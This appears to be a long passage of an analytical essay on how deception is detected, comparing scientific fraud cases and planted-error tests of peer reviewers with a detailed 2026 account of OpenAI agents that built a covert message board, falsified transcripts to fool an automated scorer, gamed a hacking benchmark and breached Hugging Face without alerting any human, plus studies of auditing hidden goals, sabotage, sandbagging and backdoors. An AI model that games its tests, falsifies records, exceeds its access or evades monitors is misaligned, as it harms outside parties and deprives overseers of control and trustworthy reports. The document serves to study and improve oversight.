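Three cases can't establish this, especially when they were chosen because critics caught them quickly. In the 48-month model used earlier for retractions, chance alone would expose about 12% of fabricated papers within six months (1 − e^(−6/48)). Anyone who studied only those papers would find plausible reasons why they were caught so soon, even though the model includes no such reasons.

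A fabricated study that names a real company may also go undetected because nobody contacts the company. Such studies are missing from the comparison, so these cases can't show how often an outside source leads to detection. To find out, researchers could randomly select papers that rely on data from a company, hospital or survey firm, ask each supposed supplier whether it provided the data, and request records after every denial. This would also help editors estimate how often genuine suppliers deny involvement by mistake.

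## AI agents at OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had records on its own computers of its AI agents breaking the rules, so it could learn of this without calling an outside organization such as a hospital or a survey firm. But 68 days passed between the first unauthorized note from one agent to others and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents. By then, agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

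Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the whole incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week of the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The warnings

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. OpenAI meant to isolate such agents from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet, but they could all fetch software packages from a shared internal service. The agent left a note there asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own.

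| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message board activity | 14 |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the agents but let the run continue | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 54 |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 65 |
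| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the agents | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 69 |

The internal team that noticed the message board in late May also saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also realized that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason, but scanning a network may have seemed normal for a model taking a hacking test.

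A week later the agents were using the service so heavily that it went down. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Other responders at the company had identified the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response.

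The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of credentials linked to the same service, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours. It did not yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the breach.

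The time to first suspicion was therefore about 14 days, and OpenAI stopped the agents 54 days later. Nearly 80% of the delay came after someone had noticed the behavior. Most of the delay in Yoshitaka Fujii's case also came after a warning, but it lasted years.

These figures depend on when the count begins. The total would be 90 days if counted from 20 April, when OpenAI's timeline records an agent writing a file to the service. The first note was unauthorized but not deceptive, since it openly asked for help. The earliest falsified records that METR describes date from 9 July, ten days before the final alert.

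### Why the message board came back

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest transcripts that METR examined begin at about 21:00 UTC that day, and OpenAI's timeline records a message between agents about 19 hours later, at 16:01 on 8 July. The agents were using a different feature of the same service. That night one of them started a second board, which became the main one. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

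OpenAI's summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the loss of the first board as a side effect of the rebuild. Responders were trying to close the route to administrator control, not to stop the agents from communicating, and many agents still shared the rebuilt service.

The agents also still had a reason to seek help. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI let some agents work for days and found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board.

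Training probably contributed too. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that model had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had changed little, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the behavior. If so, deleting the messages could not undo what the model had learned. However, the evidence is a trend within one training run, not an experiment comparing models trained with and without a message board.

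The second board also outlasted the attack. METR found that a later group of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted some of the earlier agents' methods. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that others had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another tasks, reserved shared equipment and, near the end, signed messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

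About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a security team that needed a day to act on an alert would have been too late. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own alert.

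OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way.

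METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, so most had both motives. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its answer.

### Falsified records

The agents' concern about the scorer led them to tamper with their transcripts. METR found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. In these entries, the recorded command or result did not match what had happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, such as a command that returned a made-up word.

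When agents explained in their written reasoning why they wanted to alter a transcript, they were always targeting the automated scorer, never a person. They also often planned how to get past automated security checks, but seldom mentioned hiding anything from humans. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face. In one, an agent proposed a malicious change to the company's private code and labeled it temporary diagnostics.

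The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, perhaps because they expected the scorer to ignore it. They described the cheating plainly in their reasoning and sometimes celebrated when a false entry worked. An investigator could therefore compare the altered record with the agent's own account of altering it. Agents that expected a person to read their reasoning might not leave such an account.

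OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries METR found in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean that agents never managed to change earlier entries, and METR found no successful case of that either.

The 7% is a minimum. METR's search missed at least one agent that had falsified entries, and more skillful falsification might leave no trace. METR thinks such traceless falsification is unlikely, because it would expect to also see some attempts between crude tests and perfect concealment. This is reasonable for the week METR studied, but it did not examine the period after 13 July, when agents gained much greater control over OpenAI's systems.

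### No agent alerted a person

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. The search returned ten results, three to six of which were genuine. None of those agents alerted a human. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user." and did not pursue the idea. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that asked the other agents for urgent containment after it saw a private key in the logs.

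If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting someone, the chance of no report would have been only about 5% (0.9975¹²⁰⁰). But the agents were not independent. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of the same model, so if one copy was unlikely to report, the others probably were too. Adding more copies may therefore do little to increase the chance of a report.

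A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that recognized the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes others, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Neither organization counted the refusals, and none of the 12 searches METR ran across its full set of transcripts was for agents that declined to join.

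Agents sometimes dropped a plan when another agent objected. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials used in the attack.

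In other cases, agents set aside their doubts after a message from the group. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did, although many recognized that the attack was outside their task.

Human colleagues are a much better source of warnings than these agents were. Researchers reported Diederik Stapel, for example, but they knew whom they could tell. The agents saw no obvious way to reach a person, though they didn't look for one. OpenAI had also trained the main model to collaborate with other agents. The incident therefore can't show how the agents would behave if their instructions named someone to contact.

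### Reconstructing the week

METR had far better evidence than the committee that investigated Jan Hendrik Schön, who had deleted almost all his raw data. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and, for 93 of them, found the exact action that had produced each one. This let the investigators follow an idea from one agent to the next and read why each had acted on it.

Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the access free.

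GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice to read the transcripts because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of the malicious change labeled as diagnostics did not make clear that the label was deceptive. It also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident of being able to recognize a lie. The count of agents that considered alerting a person also depends on this model.

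METR's findings depended as much on which transcripts it received as on how it read them. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check by METR suggested that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI repeated the check and estimated the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then provided a set that covered a little over 90% of the message board activity. METR recognized the successful falsification only on its third visit, in mid-August, more than five weeks after it began. The two-day investigation originally planned would have missed the falsification.

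### Limits and objections

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the incident. The only public account of what happened to the warnings in May and June is therefore OpenAI's own.

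METR could not run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also argued that an investigation can't be independent when the company being investigated can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

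METR contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive and reported falsified records that OpenAI plays down in its own account, so the objection is strongest for the questions METR could not ask. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI released its account in stages. The statement of 21 July credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the earlier warnings. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI staff described the events of May at a security conference on 5 August,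 and the company published the full report three weeks later. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the report left out the exact instructions the agents had received. METR describes those instructions in outline. Each agent was told to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

### Would better monitoring have caught it?

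OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents hid so little. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior, so testing them on the same incident doesn't show they would catch unfamiliar kinds.

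OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, responders would have 200 false alarms to sort through. A hacking test could easily produce that many, because the agents are supposed to attack software and the monitor has to detect when they attack the wrong target.

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's claim about the safeguards on its public products. Its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work, but OpenAI had switched them off because they would also have flagged the assigned tasks. A more promising safeguard is a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

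An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders correctly traced it to the agents. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If someone had rated the June alert as severe, this rule would have stopped the run that day. But a pause may not be enough. OpenAI paused some tests in early July and restarted them within days, after blocking the known route to administrator control. The leaders responsible for that response did not know that the message board existed.

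## Planted errors and hidden goals: tests of peer reviewers and AI auditors

METR found false entries in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined, but nobody knows how many it missed. Nobody knows how many scientific frauds went undetected either. Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of deceptions, and in real cases we know only about the ones somebody found.

Researchers can measure how much deception reviewers and auditors catch by planting it themselves. If they put ten errors into a manuscript and a reviewer reports three, the detection rate is 30%. An audit of AI systems with no planted deception can't produce a detection rate. *Gram* (2026), for example, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of simulated tasks that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, but that figure doesn't show how much misbehavior the automated audit missed.

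### Errors planted in manuscripts

In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee of the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on two of the errors on average. About one in six found none, and *The Peer Review Process* notes that nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to how many errors they found.

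*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Of the nine major errors, reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. A favorable review is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's soundness than it looks, because the reviewer has often missed a major error.

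Training helped only a little. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, reports in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. This comparison comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, and Cochrane rates its certainty as low. According to ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

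Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If each had an independent 30% chance of finding a given error, two reviewers would catch it 51% of the time and three 66% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors.

These rates probably also overstate how often reviewers would detect skilled fabrication. Reviewers could find the planted errors by reading the paper, whereas a paper based on invented patients may contain no visible errors. Reviewers can miss even visible problems. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an earlier test in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realize that its results failed to support its conclusions.

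### AI reviewers

AI systems now do much better on some planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave them to 12 AI reviewers. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted number to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. The best system in astrophysics found 70.6% of the errors, and a different system found 81.1% in machine learning. The weakest found fewer than 3%.

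These results don't show that the best AI reviewers are more than twice as good as the *BMJ*'s human ones, because the two groups reviewed different papers and a program can check many of the AI test's errors by arithmetic or algebra. Zubeldia and colleagues also built Skepthical, the system that did best in astrophysics. They fixed its design before the test papers appeared, so they could not have adjusted it to suit those papers.

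Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions on what to check. The model and tools were the same. With the short request, it just read each paper and replied, whereas with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 longer programs to test the papers' numbers and mathematics.

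Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code never retrieved the cited papers, although it had access to them. It found only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 47%. In machine learning, however, requiring retrieval gave no advantage, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature better.

Other AI reviewers have performed no better than the *BMJ*'s human reviewers. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. It ran on a much smaller model than the leading systems in the other test, which may explain part of the difference. Sometimes the system identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

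The systems also raised false alarms. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave them unaltered copies of the papers, fewer than 10% of the objections from most systems were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an editor would need to check them before writing to an author.

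### Searching for a hidden goal

The equivalent test for AI oversight is an auditing game, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another tries to identify it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores by reward hacking and to conceal that goal. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

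With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could repeat the game many times from the same starting point.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If attempts failed independently, ten of them would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The actual rate was lower, which suggests that the agents often made the same mistakes or that correct answers got lost among wrong ones.

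The agents relied heavily on tools for searching the model's training data and for examining its internal computations. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the 42% may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar model. A different agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person still had to read the suspicious conversations it produced.

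### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an auditing agent on a wider range of targets. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could write a limited amount while investigating each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

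The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which sometimes drew out material that the target would not reveal in conversation. The agent was allowed ten guesses, which is generous because a company that received ten accusations about a model would still have to find out which was true.

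Results varied widely around this average. The agent detected a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts using conversation alone. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts, but with the best tool it succeeded in 15. Success also depended on how a model had learned its behavior. The average rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest.

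The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools. One tool showed that a model's internal activity was related to competitive programming, a clue to the faked solutions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries of test conversations described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

People who rely on summaries can also miss evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a researcher two hours to judge five models with help from an automated auditor. Three of the models would sabotage Anthropic's work, and two were benign. The researcher classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve about one time in 32. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

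The auditor had usually recognized the sabotage in individual conversations but left much of it out of its overall report. Averages can easily hide sabotage too. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1. The average is 1.045, barely higher than for a harmless model, but sorting the conversations by score puts those 10 at the top. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

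These saboteurs made no special effort to hide, so the result is a minimum standard for an audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game. A team spent 160 person-hours on five models, some of which concealed their abilities in tests, and misjudged four, including all three benign ones.

### AI systems as investigators

A 2026 test measured how well AI models could work out what happened in an incident from its records. Twelve models received the logs of another message board, which OpenAI agents had used on a German wiki, and wrote reports on it. The testers scored each report mainly by how many of the human investigators' findings it contained. The best model's average score was 51.5%.

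GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had used to read transcripts, scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. Extra time did not help every model. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. They suggested it about as rarely when the testers relabeled the agents as Anthropic's, so this is not good evidence of loyalty to OpenAI. The task was easier than METR's in one respect, because the models didn't have to discover that their records were incomplete.

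AI investigators do better when a calculation can settle the question. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined small networks that make medical predictions. Some of the networks contained a planted relationship. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs that had one and raised no false alarm in 21 runs that didn't. A run typically took 13 minutes. The largest network had 38,401 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, whereas large language models have billions.

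### How far the results carry over

People in an auditing game know that something may be wrong, which helps them a great deal. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, describes an earlier experiment on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a secret phrase. Asked which model in a pair contained a backdoor, an AI model was right for all 17 pairs, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. An overseer usually has to judge a single model without knowing whether anything is wrong with it.

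Bulut then gave the AI reviewer a one-page summary of how additional training had changed a small model. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with the main backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. This is a good result, but backdoors may be much rarer in practice. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a reviewer with these rates would flag about nine models with backdoors and 219 without in a set of 10,000. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, three of the five models were saboteurs, so a suspicious auditor had a good chance of being right.

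It is also unclear how well planted behaviors represent those that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often, but the training method still greatly affected how easily tools could detect the quirk from a model's internal activity. More realistic methods often made it harder to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that tools that help auditors find planted behaviors may not help with natural ones.

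These tests could also understate how well auditors would do in real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face described their cheating openly in their written reasoning. An auditor who failed to expose one of the trained models might still have caught those agents quickly, if anyone had asked for an audit.

Time limits probably make auditors look worse than they are, because a company could investigate a suspicious model for weeks. But a company with many models to check may spend even less time on each than the testers allowed.

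### Why a detection rate is not a delay

Tests time the auditor from receiving the model or manuscript to giving the right answer. In practice, the deception may have begun years before somebody decides to look, and an editor or manager may take months to act on the answer. The 13 minutes that GPT-6 Astra typically needed therefore cover only the investigation. In Yoshitaka Fujii's case, most of the delay came after his critics had published their evidence, so a faster analysis would have made little difference.

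To turn a detection rate into a delay, one also has to know how often audits take place. Suppose that a company audits a model every six months, that a deception starts at a random time between audits, and that each audit has the same independent chance *p* of finding it. The average wait for the first audit is three months, and every failed audit adds six. The average delay is then

6 × (1/*p* − 1/2) months.

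At a detection rate of 50%, that is nine months. But this assumes that all deceptions are equally easy to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues' results show that they aren't. Their agent found the concern for animal welfare in 94% of attempts and the bias against AI regulation, in one model, in 6%. An equal mix of the two also has an average detection rate of 50%, but a much longer delay:

| Type of deception | Chance per audit | Average delay |
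|---|---|---|
| All equally easy to find | 50% | 9 months |
| Easy | 94% | 3 months |
| Hard | 6% | 93 months |
| Half easy, half hard | 50% on average | 48 months |

Even an average delay of 93 months may be an underestimate for behaviors that are hard to detect, because repeated audits are not fully independent. If an auditor misses a behavior because the method can't reveal it, repeating the same audit every six months will probably miss it too. Better tools could shorten the delay much more than more frequent audits would. With the best tool, the agent found the bias against regulation in 15 of 16 attempts, which would cut the average delay for that behavior from 93 months to about three.

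## Who found the deception, which checks failed and what shortened the delay

Tests with planted errors measure how well reviewers search when asked. In real cases, someone first has to decide to look, and that person's job is seldom to catch fraud. The people who exposed the ten deceptions below include graduate students, an office assistant, a neurologist, and two political scientists who wanted to extend a study they admired.

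### Ten cases compared

Where nobody knows when the deception began, the table starts from publication.

| Case | Start | First suspicion | Action | Finder | Decisive evidence | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | February 2000 or earlier | Autumn 2001 | September 2002 | Bell Labs colleagues and outside physicists | Identical curves in different papers | Co-authors, managers, peer review, replication |
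| STAP cells | August 2012 or earlier | August 2012 | March 2014 | Online commenters | Spliced gel, reused images | Co-authors, peer review at *Nature* |
| Stapel | 2004 or earlier | By 2006 | September 2011 | Three junior researchers | Anomalies in data files, then a confession | Co-authors, dissertation examiners, peer review, replication |
| Fujii | 1993 | April 2000 | February 2012 | Outside anesthesiologists, later an editor | No ethics approval, no original data | Co-authors, peer review, regulators |
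| Poisson | 1977 | June 1990 | February 1991 | Assistant at the trial's head office | Conflicting versions of medical reports | Routine audits |
| 2006 Alzheimer's paper | March 2006 or earlier | By January 2022 | June 2024 | Neurologist at another university | Copied bands in images | Co-authors, peer review, replication |
| LaCour | December 2014 | January 2015 | May 2015 | Researchers extending the study | Survey firm's denial, imitated survey data | Senior co-author, peer review |
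| Surgisphere, *Lancet* paper | 22 May 2020 | By 28 May 2020 | 4 June 2020 | Outside researchers and reporters | Impossible death counts, refusal of a full audit | Co-authors, peer review |
| Toner-Rodgers | November 2024 | January 2025 | May 2025 | Outside computer scientist | Not disclosed by MIT | Academic advisers |
| OpenAI's agents | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | Internal team, then a security alert | Unusual use of credentials | Review of an earlier alert, other agents |

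The decisive evidence usually came from comparing two records. Schön's papers contained matching curves that should have been different. In Montreal, two reports of the same operation disagreed. LaCour's paper described a project that the survey firm had never heard of. Peer review and replication do not require anyone to examine the original records, which helps explain why they did so poorly at finding deception.

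In six of the ten cases, more time passed after the first suspicion than before it. The exceptions are Schön, Poisson and the Alzheimer's paper, and the STAP case can't be classified because the start of the deception is too uncertain. Nobody made the key comparison for 13 years in Poisson's case and 16 years in the Alzheimer's case, although each comparison took little effort once somebody thought of it.

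People close to the work did not always expose the deception. Co-authors missed it in seven cases, often because one person controlled the data. Poisson's data managers knew about the false entries because they had made some of them, but they did not report them.

### Whistleblowers in a larger sample

Ten unusually well-documented cases can't show how often each kind of person or check exposes fraud. Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012) examined a larger collection in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*. Their table lists a whistleblower as a source of the discovery in 21 of its 40 entries, and as the only source in 19. Peer review and replication exposed few of the frauds.

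This was a convenience sample of cases that were easy to find, which tend to be the ones that attracted publicity. A complaint from inside a laboratory often leads to an investigation, a public report and news stories, but when an editor quietly turns down a suspicious paper, there is no public case to count. For instance, the manuscripts that authors withdrew when Miyakawa asked for raw data would not appear in a list of scandals.

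The effect could be large. If whistleblowers exposed only 20% of discovered frauds, but their cases were four times as likely as others to become public, they would account for half of the public cases. The bias would be larger still if fraudsters who work alone, with no colleagues to become suspicious, are less likely to be caught at all.

The sample is also old. Six of the ten cases in the table came to light after 2012, and outsiders found five of them, mostly using data, images or comments available online. Those cases are no more representative than the earlier ones, but the share of frauds that outsiders discover may well have grown.

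### Fraud against employers

Businesses have investigated far more fraud than universities have. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organization they worked for, usually by stealing from it. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Falsified papers retracted from prominent journals stood for a median of 28 months, but that includes the time taken to investigate and retract them.

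Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audits and 13% for reviews by management. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of all the frauds. About another third of the tips came from customers and vendors, who may notice that an invoice or a payment is wrong. Fabricated research has few equivalents of these customers and vendors, because readers don't usually lose money when a measurement is false.

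Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Falsified papers by senior researchers also went unretracted for much longer than those by junior researchers.

Tips exposed the most frauds, but not especially early. Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring and 6 for those caught by surveillance. Those two methods together caught only about 5% of the cases, perhaps because they work best on frauds that leave an obvious trace right away.

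ACFE also compared organizations that had a particular control in place when the fraud occurred with organizations that didn't:

| Control | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 9 months | 16 months |
| Management review | 10 months | 18 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 8 months | 12 months |
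| Hotline | 12 months | 17 months |
| Code of conduct | 12 months | 18 months |
| External audit of financial statements | 12 months | 15 months |
| Employee support programs | 12 months | 12 months |

The report calls the first three the "most effective" controls, but these figures don't show that any of them shortened a fraud, because organizations with one control tend to have others too. Among organizations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline and 52% used surprise audits, compared with 24% and 16% of smaller ones. Frauds were exposed six months sooner at organizations with a code of conduct, a slightly larger difference than for a hotline, but a written instruction to be honest seems unlikely to have caused that by itself.

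Suppose frauds last 8 months at banks and 16 months at other businesses, whatever controls they use. If only the banks carried out surprise audits, the survey would show exactly the difference in the table, even though the audits had no effect. Real organizations are not so neatly divided, but frauds at the banks and other financial firms in the survey did last a median of 8 months.

Twelve months may be too high for a typical detected fraud, because each examiner described only the largest fraud they had recently finished investigating, and larger frauds tend to last longer. Examiners also had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The survey leaves out undetected frauds, so better oversight can raise the average by uncovering old cases, as it can with retractions.

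In its survey results, ACFE probably overstates the effect of fraud awareness training because it ignores the base rate. It reports that trained employees were more than twice as likely to give a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organizations trained their employees, so about 67% of the tips would come from trained employees even if training made no difference. The figures suggest that training raised the chance of a tip by roughly 20%, and other differences between the organizations could explain even that.

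### The cost of questioning Francesca Gino's data

Tips depend on people willing to give them. The case of Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor known for research on honesty, gives some idea of the risks such people can face. Gino denies wrongdoing.

Zoé Ziani was a doctoral student when she began to doubt a 2014 paper by Gino and two co-authors, which reported that professional networking makes people feel dirty. Ziani writes in her public statement *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* that her adviser insisted for more than a year that she build on the paper. In 2018 she told the adviser that she didn't trust the paper. She suspected only that the authors had picked the most favorable results, but the adviser implied that she was making a very serious accusation.

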